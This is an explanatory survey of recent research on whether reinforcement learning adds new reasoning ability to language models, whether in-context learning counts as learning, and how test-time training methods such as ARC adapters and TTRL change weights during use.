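RL clearly makes a model answer correctly more often. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. To test this, they give the RL-trained model and its base model, the version before RL, many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right.

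Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on math, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For math, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, along with a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

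The order can reverse. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 50% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 95% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before RL | Average pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. After RL, there were fewer Minerva problems with low success rates, and more that the model either nearly always solved or never solved. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could.

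The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RL model's answers, and found that it was likely to produce most of them. They concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently without adding new ones. But this test covered only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

By contrast, a model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested. They take this to mean that the distilled model learned ways of reasoning that its base model lacked.

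### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes be right by chance. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed among them at random would have a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A model that can rule out some numbers would do better.

Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained with RL. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters to check each one several times.

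The base model again caught up with the RL model on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed clearly ahead by the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was small on easier benchmarks, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's reasoning chains are sound. Sound chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 10% of the time. In a large group, the average advantage is then +1.46 for sound chains and −0.36 for flawed ones, even though the grading program never checks the reasoning. The argument fails if a flawed shortcut reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning does.

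After 180 steps of one training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on faulty chains of reasoning.

The main weakness of this reply is the automatic judge. It makes mistakes, and since DeepSeek distilled it from a reasoning model, it might prefer solutions written in that style. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of lucky guesses and read some solutions themselves. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For the hardest AIME problems they found one for 5 out of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes were not all accidents. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming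 results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

### Sampling without training

If RL only makes a model's likely solutions more likely, choosing tokens differently at inference might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this with base models in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sample complete answers in proportion to p⁴, where p is the probability the model gives an answer. An answer twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as probable.

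Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, which differs from sharpening the distribution over complete answers. Suppose an answer can begin with token a, which leads to one completion with a probability of 40%, or with token b, which leads to three completions with a probability of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives 0.4² = 0.16 for a and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for b, so a is the better start. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens instead gives 0.4² = 0.16 for a and 0.6² = 0.36 for b, which favors b.

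The software cannot list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result in stages.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The software compares the old and new versions by their probabilities under the base model. It always accepts the new version if this comparison favors it, and sometimes accepts it otherwise.
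4. After ten rewrites, the model continues with the next block.

This procedure is inference because it changes only the context, using no reward, verifier or gradient step. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and the GRPO model had trained on math. The first-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were as follows:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
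| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The sampling method nearly matched RL in math and science and did better in programming. Its answers were also more varied than RL's, so it did better when the model had several attempts at each problem. But low temperature alone produced most of the improvement over the base model. And some of the largest gains over RL were on Phi-3.5-mini, where RL was easy to beat because it had lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

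The method also generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500, and it repeats this extra work for every question. With RL, the developer does most of the extra computation once, during training. Later work has tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, starts the rewrites where the model was uncertain about the next token. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates on uncertain points and reports speedups of up to 12.6 times.

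On harder problems, the results were much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested Karan and Du's method on their model with 4 billion weights. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for RL. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 9.6%, no better than ordinary sampling and well below the base model's 16.7% when always choosing its most probable token. RL reached 23.1%. The sampler also left more AIME answers unfinished and made the model repeat itself more often. At least in this setting, RL did more than sharpen the base model's probabilities.

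### A few decisions in each answer

To locate what RL had changed, Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the RL model side by side. They took the next token from the RL model wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. The researchers also tested parts of this procedure separately on the same 120 AIME problems.

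| Method | Right on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, plus the base model's top choice wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The RL model's choice wherever the two models disagreed | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The RL model usually began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with this word, without changing its weights, produced about a third of the gain from RL. Most of the remaining gain depended on the RL model's choices later in the answer. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "wait" did not have the same effect.

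The base model could evidently do much of the reasoning once it had the right ways to start and change direction. However, it didn't choose these reliably by itself, and the software could supply them only by consulting the RL model at every token. A small share of tokens from the RL model can also change everything that follows. With them, the base model's answers became nearly as long as the RL model's.

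With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. This supports the finding by Yue and colleagues that RL reduces variety, but suggests that a system can keep most of RL's gain on the first attempt while losing less of that variety.

### Longer training and composed skills

The RL runs in these comparisons may have been too short or too narrow to produce new abilities, as Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged RL. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team saw new patterns of reasoning after long training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had trained on a single subject and stopped before the model could explore much. Wen and colleagues also cite a study by Chen and others in which RL improved pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting advantage in programming.

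Training runs vary greatly in length. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, while Zhang and colleagues used their model from step 460. Yue and colleagues tried 32 answers per question instead of 8, which helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the RL model. They left open whether much more training would change this.

A model can also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four artificial systems of rules that the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. In one system, each item consists of three letters. To combine two items, the model converts each letter to a number (A = 0, B = 1, and so on), adds the numbers position by position, and converts the sums back to letters, starting again at A after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B.

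The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps, only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight after RL. Their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

Multiplication accounts for much of the effect. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves a five-step problem 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. Raising the rate for each step to 70% increases this to 0.7⁵ = 16.8%. In the experiment, a model's accuracy on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on whole problems well.

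The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models declined less. Average reward can rise while a few skills decline if the gains elsewhere are larger.

Wang and colleagues conclude that RL can create new abilities, but their result depends on how many failed attempts count as lacking an ability. Failing 128 times in a row shows only that the success rate is probably below about 2.3%. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would have a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. If such a model failed 128 times, its success after RL might look like a new ability, even though 1,000 attempts would probably have shown that RL had made an existing success more frequent. Allowing unlimited attempts would not settle the question, because even random tokens would eventually produce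 a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues point out.

The experiment shows how RL can make progress on a problem the model almost never solves. GRPO gets no signal from a group of five-step answers that are all wrong, but it can reward individual steps, which the model sometimes gets right. If the model never gets one of the steps right, rewards for its own answers cannot teach that step. The developer would then have to provide the missing knowledge another way, such as through a worked example or a stronger teacher.

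All these studies used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Whichever side is right, RL is usually a clear improvement for someone who asks one of these smaller models for a single answer. The dispute matters more to a developer who can run hundreds of attempts and reliably check them, because the base model may then solve problems that the RL model misses.

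## Whether learning from the prompt counts as learning

A model can pick up a rule from its prompt that no one trained it on. Suppose a user makes up the word "tovik" and writes:

The tovik of 3 is 5. The tovik of 5 is 9. The tovik of 10 is 19. The tovik of 7 is

A capable model will probably continue with 13, because doubling the number and subtracting 1 fits all three examples. Its weights do not change.

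Researchers call this in-context learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to the 2020 paper by Brown and others that introduced the language model GPT-3. They used it for a model's ability to use what it learned in pretraining to infer and perform a new task from its context alone. The context may contain examples, as here, or just instructions. A prompt with several examples is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot.

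People who agree that only the context and the activations have changed still disagree about whether the model has learned anything.

### The argument from fixed weights

The simplest argument that it has not learned goes like this:

1. Learning changes a model's weights.
2. In-context learning does not change the weights.
3. Therefore, in-context learning is not learning.

Nobody disputes that the weights stay fixed while a model processes a prompt. The claim that all learning changes weights is harder to defend, because many definitions of learning don't mention weights. Psychologists commonly define learning as a lasting change in behavior that results from experience. Computer scientists commonly say that a program learns if it gets better at a task with experience.

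Some standard machine-learning methods have no weights to change. A nearest-neighbor spam filter, for example, stores emails that people have labeled. When a new email arrives, the filter finds the most similar stored ones and copies their label. Textbooks treat this as a learning algorithm, although it only stores examples and looks them up.

Formal definitions of learning also tend to be based on the learner's errors. In the "probably approximately correct" framework, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, a learner succeeds if, given enough examples, it is very likely to find a rule with a small error. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) adapts this framework to a pretrained model that receives its examples in a prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) also defines in-context learning by how close the model's prediction for a new input is to the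 right value.

The psychologists' requirement that a change be "lasting" is harder to meet, since the tovik examples stop affecting the model's output when they leave the context. But how long a change lasts doesn't depend only on whether it is in the weights. A product can keep a conversation open for weeks, and a developer can discard newly trained weights within an hour.

### Networks that adapt through their activations

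Recurrent networks are another difficulty for the argument. They read their input one step at a time and carry a set of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Suppose a very simple one keeps an estimate h of how often a slot machine pays out, and updates it after every play:

h ← 0.9h + 0.1r

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the weights stay fixed at 0.9 and 0.1. If the network starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each of two machines, wins on machine A and loses on machine B, its estimates become 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. A network that chooses the machine with the higher estimate will now play A.

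In 2016, Duan et al. and Wang et al. trained recurrent networks to find their own ways of adapting like this. They trained each network on many related tasks, adjusting its weights so that it earned more reward over the course of a task. They then fixed the weights and gave the network new tasks.

Suppose one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates are assigned to the machines at random in each new task. A network that ignored its results would win 50% of the time on average. To do better, a network has to use the rewards it has received, and if its weights are fixed, it can carry that information only in its activations.

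If learning must change weights, then this network never learns which machine is better, even when it reliably ends up choosing that machine. The word can be used that way, but then in-context learning is excluded by definition, and excluding it adds nothing to what we know about the model.

### Whether the prompt teaches or only reminds

Another objection to calling this learning is that examples in a prompt merely help the model find an ability it already has. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes this view, describing in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. Xie and others formalized the idea in 2022 by treating the model as using the rules of probability to infer which task it faces.

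The first tovik example, 3 and 5, fits two rules, "add 2" and "double and subtract 1". Suppose the model gives each a probability of 50%. The second example, 5 and 9, rules out adding 2, which would give 7, so all the probability moves to the doubling rule. The model could apply both rules before it read the prompt, so it only needed the examples to identify which one the user meant.

Still, the weights did not contain the fact that "tovik" stands for this rule. A person who solved the puzzle would also rely on arithmetic she already knew, and we would still say she had learned what the word means. Updating probabilities on new evidence is a standard model of learning, so describing the process this way does not rule out learning.

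Experiments with wrong labels give a better idea of how much a model takes from its examples. Min and others (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, so a film review might be marked "positive" or "negative" regardless of what it said. Performance fell only a little. The models had apparently taken the format and the kind of text from the prompt and relied on pretraining to choose the labels.

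Jerry Wei and others later found that larger models do begin to follow switched labels. If a model labels a glowing review "negative" because positive reviews are labeled that way in the examples, it has taken the labeling rule from the prompt, even though the rule contradicts what it learned in pretraining. How far in-context learning goes beyond retrieval therefore seems to vary with the model and the task.

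### A gradient step inside a forward pass

Some researchers have argued that the forward pass can itself run a learning algorithm. The idea is easiest to see in linear regression, where the task is to find an unknown number w from pairs (x, y) that satisfy y = w·x.

Given the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query x = 4, an ordinary program could start with w = 0 and reduce the loss ½Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² by gradient descent. At w = 0, the gradient is −(1·3 + 2·6) = −15. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step gives w = 3, and the program predicts 3 × 4 = 12.

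Attention can produce the same number directly. Linear attention is a simplified form that leaves out the exponentials and outputs Σ(q·kᵢ)vᵢ. Let the query q be 4, the keys be the values of x, and the values vᵢ be 0.2 times the values of y. The output is

(4 × 1) × 0.6 + (4 × 2) × 1.2 = 2.4 + 9.6 = 12

This works for any set of examples, because Σ(x·xᵢ)(η·yᵢ) equals (η·Σxᵢyᵢ)·x, and η·Σxᵢyᵢ is the value of w after one gradient step from zero with learning rate η. The transformer's weights stay fixed. The w that "learns" belongs to a small imaginary model, and the attention layer gets to 12 without computing w = 3 as an intermediate step.

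*Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes two 2023 studies, by separate groups, of transformers trained on many problems of this kind. Akyürek's group found that the models could imitate gradient descent and ridge regression, a version of linear regression that penalizes large weights. Von Oswald's group found that the models approximated gradient descent and could also learn a refined version that corrects for the curvature of the loss.

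A transformer can implement gradient descent with suitable weights, but training may not find them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) shows that, for a simplified attention layer trained on random regression problems, the best possible weights carry out one step of gradient descent, with the step size adjusted separately for different directions. Further layers can each add another step.

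These results all depend on strong assumptions. The prompts contain neat pairs of numbers from a known type of function, and the proofs mostly use linear attention. The models are also trained specifically to solve such prompts, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that these assumptions make the theory a poor guide to real language models. They point out that the hand-constructed weights in some proofs have properties that real models' weights lack. They also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model pretrained on natural text. The results of the comparison varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples, and the two methods changed the output probabilities in different ways. Shen and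 colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

Their results do not rule out that language models run some other learning algorithm in the forward pass, but the tovik prompt works even if they run none.

### Context as a change to the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found an exact formula for the change to the weights that would have the same effect as the context. The formula doesn't require linear attention or a particular type of prompt.

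In each layer, the output of attention goes into a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the output of attention for some query without the context, and a + δ the output with it. We are looking for a matrix M that makes up for removing the context:

(W + M)a = W(a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves Ma = Wδ. Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

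M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying M by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The formula multiplies a single column, Wδ, by a single row, aᵀ, so every row of M is a multiple of aᵀ. Such a matrix has rank 1. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the column and row together contain 2,000 numbers, which determine all million entries of M.

With one weight and one input, the formula becomes M = W·δ/a. Suppose W = 2, and the same context adds 0.5 to the input for each of two queries.

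| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Input without context | 1 | 2 |
| Input with context | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Output with context (W = 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Weight needed for the same output without context | 3 | 2.5 |
| Equivalent change in the weight | +1 | +0.5 |

The context has the same effect as adding 1 to the weight for query A, but only 0.5 for query B. Adding 1 for query B would give 3 × 2 = 6 instead of 5. So the context's effect across both queries is not equivalent to learning one new weight. The stored weight remains 2 throughout.

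Real transformers add the output of attention back in after the small network, so an exact match also requires changing the network's bias, a set of weights that it adds rather than multiplies by. Dherin and colleagues checked the full formula in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The layers' outputs with the context matched those with the changed weights to about one part in a million.

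### What the equivalence leaves out

Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes the change in weights. The hardware runs an ordinary forward pass with the context, and the formula describes a different computation that would give the same output.

They also show that, as the model reads more tokens, the equivalent weights change in a way that looks like gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly a matter of algebra, since any series of changes can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss. If a weight W goes from 2 to 3 for any reason, we can define the loss as −W, whose gradient is −1, and a step with a learning rate of 1 then adds 1 to the weight. The same construction works even if the change makes the model worse.

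The formula also applies to prompts that contain no task and to models with random, untrained weights, so it isn't enough to show that a model is learning. Showing that also requires evidence that the equivalent changes improve the model's answers.

Some evidence suggests that the weight changes equivalent to a prompt resemble those made by training. In their regression experiments, Dherin and colleagues also trained the model on the prompt's examples with real gradient steps. Both kinds of weight change reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, they proved that the change equivalent to the prompt is exactly one step of gradient descent on the regression problem. Nobody has shown that this also happens when a chatbot reads a page of instructions.

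A developer could try to store a single change that compromises between queries. In the example, a change of +0.6 is the best least-squares fit for the two queries, giving outputs of 2.6 and 5.2 instead of 3 and 5. Dherin and colleagues built such a "thought patch" for a one-layer transformer by combining the equivalent changes for up to 100 queries. With enough queries, the patch also worked well for new ones. Adding it to the stored weights would actually change them, and the change would remain after the context was gone.

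*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extends the rank-1 result from the last token and first layer to every position and layer. It also includes layer normalization, a rescaling step that most language models use. Each position and layer has its own equivalent weight change, which makes it even harder to think of the context as one new set of weights.

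Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formula in five-layer transformers on regression problems with two input numbers. They did not test language models, and their analysis covers only one step of generation, while a chatbot's answer takes hundreds of steps.

### Distilling a learning algorithm

In-context learning can also involve trial and error. In-context reinforcement learning puts the model's earlier attempts and their rewards into its context, and the model does better on later attempts without any change to its weights.

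The name comes from Laskin and others, who described a method called algorithm distillation in 2022. It works in three stages.

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm practices many tasks, and the software records its whole history on each one, from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones.
2. A transformer learns to predict the next action in these histories. Because the actions get better over time, good predictions have to include the improvement.
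3. The developers fix the transformer's weights and give it a new task. It acts, reads the results in its context and acts again.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) describe a transformer that improved even on slot-machine problems where the best machines were the opposite of those in training. It could not have done this by remembering which machines paid in training. They conclude that its forward pass must implement some kind of reinforcement learning algorithm.

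### Putting rewards in a chatbot's prompt

Song and colleagues then tested language models not trained for this purpose. Their software prompts the model to solve a problem, scores the answer, adds the answer and its score to the prompt, and repeats the process. One version alternates between instructions to try something completely different and instructions to build on earlier attempts to get a higher reward.

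They tried this with GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 4, 6 and 8 can be combined as (6 − 4) × (4 + 8). GPT-4.1 itself provided the rewards by judging after each step whether 24 could still be reached.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt with a chain of thought | 6% |
| Best-of-N | 49% |
| Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its own answers in words | 47% |
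| Attempts and rewards in the prompt, 50 attempts | 90% |

In the 90% figure, a problem counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right, so the success rate would be lower for a user who saw only the last attempt. The comparison with best-of-N is still fair because Song and colleagues let that method use the true solutions as a perfect verifier. However, best-of-N made independent attempts, while the other method could build on its earlier attempts.

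Another test used 30 scientific papers that appeared after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model received only a paper's title and had to write its abstract. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model's version contained. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. When the prompt included earlier attempts and their rewards, the score rose to 0.59 over 200 rounds.

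The weights could not contain these abstracts, so the model probably used the rewards as hints, as in a game of "hotter or colder". But the measure doesn't penalize extra words, so a model can also raise its score by writing more. Each reward also came from a comparison with the real abstract, which wouldn't exist yet for a user who needed one written.

Results were worse when Song and colleagues removed the rewards or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. They see this as evidence that language models can do reinforcement learning during inference. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adopts their description and refers to the process as policy improvement.

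### When false rewards work as well as true ones

If a model learns from rewards, false rewards should mislead it. Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026), using programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B up to 10 of its earlier attempts at a task, with true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or none in different runs.

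The model did clearly better when the prompt included earlier attempts with their true rewards than when it included no earlier attempts. It did almost as well when the worst attempts were given the highest rewards, and random or missing rewards made hardly any difference. The gain continued over 50 rounds in programming and 10 in ScienceWorld, regardless of the rewards.

The researchers then measured how often the model repeated earlier attempts. With no attempts in its prompt, 16% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts, compared with 34% when the prompt included those ten. The figure was still about 27% when every attempt was marked as a failure, and about 30% when the model was told not to repeat them. The rewards shifted the model's likelihood of repeating an attempt in the expected direction, but this effect was at most about 14% as large as the effect of showing the attempt.

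Shuffling the middle lines of the attempted programs, or inserting an error that stopped them from running, left the average score about the same. Replacing them with attempts at a different problem roughly halved it. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates what is in the prompt, as in the experiments with random labels, and that the process is closer to ordinary in-context learning than to reinforcement learning.

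Both groups used ScienceWorld and got different results, so the game alone does not explain the disagreement, but the choice of models might. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini on ScienceWorld. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and mid-range commercial ones, and say that models with more than 100 billion weights remain untested. Larger models were also the ones that followed switched labels.

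Song and colleagues found signs that rewards affect a model's internal computation. In Qwen3-32B, 29% of the attention heads they examined (separate attention operations within a layer) gave more or less attention to an answer depending on its reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But rewards can affect this computation without changing the model's behavior much, which is roughly what Kwon and colleagues observed. For now, the evidence that including earlier attempts in the prompt helps is much stronger than the evidence that their rewards are the reason.

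### Clearing the context

Suppose GPT-4.1 solves a Game of 24 problem on its 30th attempt, and the software then clears the context. The next time it gets the same four numbers, it has no record of the 29 failures or the solution, and its chance of success is the same as on its first attempt.

If the software saves the attempts and puts them back into the prompt, as with product memory, the improvement returns. Similarly, resetting a recurrent network's hidden state erases the information it has gathered about the slot machines, but not its trained ability to gather that information again.

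### What each use of "learning" commits its user to

Several uses of the word are consistent, provided the speaker accepts what follows from them.

| What learning requires | Does the model learn what "tovik" means? | What the speaker also has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the weights | No | A recurrent network never learns which slot machine is better |
| Better performance through experience | Yes | A model can learn something and lose it when the chat ends |
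| A lasting change in behavior | Only if the context lasts long enough | The answer can depend on how long a product stores its chats |
| Something that was not in the weights before | Yes, although it already knew the arithmetic | Some training is not learning |

The last row also applies to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, as Yue and colleagues concluded, then someone who dismisses in-context learning as retrieval should dismiss that training too.

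Niu and colleagues use a broader definition of test-time learning, under which software that keeps adding attempts and rewards to a prompt could count as learning, even though the model inside it stays the same.

Mistakes arise when someone changes the definition of "learning" partway through an argument. A company may say that its assistant "learns from every conversation" because it adapts within each one. Customers may then assume that the assistant will remember a correction next month or apply it for other users. A skeptic can make the opposite mistake by arguing that a model with fixed weights cannot use any information newer than its training data. Writers can avoid both mistakes by specifying "learned in context" or "learned in the weights".

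Saying that a model does reinforcement learning in its context is a stronger claim than saying that it learns there, because it implies that the rewards guide the improvement. If they do, reversing them should make the model worse, but in the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, doing so mostly did not.

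## Methods that change weights during use

Software that runs a trained model usually keeps the weights fixed, but inference does not require this. A system can receive a question, update its weights with a few gradient steps, and then answer. Researchers call this test-time training.

1. The software builds a training signal from the test input, since nobody has supplied the right answer.
2. It takes gradient steps on that signal.
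3. The model answers with the updated weights.
4. The software restores the old weights, or keeps the new ones for the next input.

The signal is the hard part. A poor one can make the model worse at the very question it is about to answer.

### Training on a picture nobody has labeled

The idea of changing a model's weights during use is older than language models. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) traces it to local learning, in which a program trains on the examples most similar to each test input before making a prediction. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to neural networks that recognize objects in pictures. These networks often fail when pictures are blurred, noisy or otherwise unlike their training data.

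The network had shared early layers followed by two branches. One branch identified the object in a picture. The other predicted whether the software had rotated the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Because the software had chosen the angle, it could compute a loss without a human label. The researchers first trained both branches together on ordinary pictures. For each new test picture, the software took ten gradient steps on the angle task, which changed the shared layers. The object branch then made its prediction using the changed layers, and the software discarded the update.

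Practice at guessing angles helps only if it moves the shared weights in a direction that also suits object recognition. Let g₁ be the gradient of the object loss and g₂ the gradient of the angle loss. A small step on the angle loss, with learning rate η, changes the object loss by about

−η(g₁·g₂)

Suppose two tasks share two weights, and test-time training takes one gradient step with learning rate η = 0.1 on the self-supervised loss, whose gradient is g₁ = (1, 2). If the gradient of the object-recognition loss is g₂ = (2, 1), the step lowers that loss by about 0.4. If g₂ = (2, −2), the same step raises it by about 0.2. Sun and colleagues proved for a simple class of models that test-time training helps when the dot product of the two gradients is positive, as in the first case.

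Their results on video frames fit this explanation. Across seven kinds of object, average accuracy rose from 42.4% with fixed weights to 45.2% with test-time training. Accuracy on ships rose from 66.7% to 77.8%, while accuracy on airplanes did not change. The researchers think the angle task makes more sense for ships and dogs, which usually appear the same way up in pictures, than for airplanes.

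Sun and colleagues also tried an online version that takes one training step per picture and keeps the updated weights. On many kinds of corrupted picture, it more than tripled the accuracy of the ordinary network, and accuracy was still rising after 50,000 pictures. This version assumes that each new picture resembles the previous ones. If the camera suddenly moved from fog to sunshine, the weights would still be adapted to fog.

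### Making practice puzzles from one puzzle

Software can train a language model on the prompt itself, and can turn any worked examples in it into exercises. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) did this for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

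The "tovik" prompt contained three examples (3 and 5, 5 and 9, 10 and 19) and a question about 7. To make an exercise from it, the software can hide one answer, say 19, and train the model to predict it from the other two examples. Hiding each answer in turn gives three exercises, and changing the order of the remaining examples brings the total to six, none of which requires the answer for 7.

ARC grids allow many more exercises, because rotating or flipping every grid, or swapping colors consistently, usually preserves the puzzle's rule. Akyürek and colleagues made up to 250 exercises per puzzle and used them to train a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle. In a final stage of ordinary test-time scaling, the model solved several transformed versions of the puzzle, and the software reversed the transformations and took a vote among the answers.

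The accuracy of a model with a billion weights rose from 5% to 29% on 80 puzzles. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Change to the method | Effect on the number of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No rotated, flipped or recolored exercises | 16 fewer |
| Exercises without the other examples in the context | 11 fewer |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 7 fewer |

In the second row, the weight updates worked best when the exercises also required in-context learning. An 8-billion-weight model solved 53.0% of the full public validation set, and 61.9% when combined with a system that writes programs. Test-time training raised accuracy less on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied language tasks, from 50.5% to 57.8%. A shared adapter did better than separate ones on that benchmark.

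These models had already trained on artificial ARC-like puzzles, so the 29% does not come from test-time training alone. The comparison with 5% is still informative because both versions saw the same examples and only one took gradient steps on them. A team that trained at test time had already won a 2023 ARC competition, according to *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calls the method a dominant approach among systems built on language models. Reasoning models later reached higher scores, so the test-time training results now matter mainly as evidence of what a few gradient steps can add to a prompt.

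### When a majority vote supplies the reward

For math questions without worked examples, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own votes as the training signal. The model writes 64 answers to each question. The software treats the most common one as correct, gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest, and updates the weights with GRPO.

TTRL stands for "test-time reinforcement learning". "Test time" means that the software trains on the test questions without their solutions, not that it trains while a user waits for a reply. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the researchers trained the model for 80 passes, sampling about 5,000 answers per problem in total, and then tested it.

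| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC, an easier competition | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA, science questions | 29.1% | 27.7% |

For each row, the model trained on the questions of that row's benchmark. Training on one math benchmark also improved scores on others, so the model had not just memorized the answers it gave most often. In one run on AMC, the average accuracy of the model's single answers after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its vote before training.

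Surprisingly, this works on AIME even though the initial vote was right only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. Most answers were wrong but differed from each other, so they didn't match the presumed answer, which was also wrong, and correctly received a reward of 0. The researchers call this a "lucky hit".

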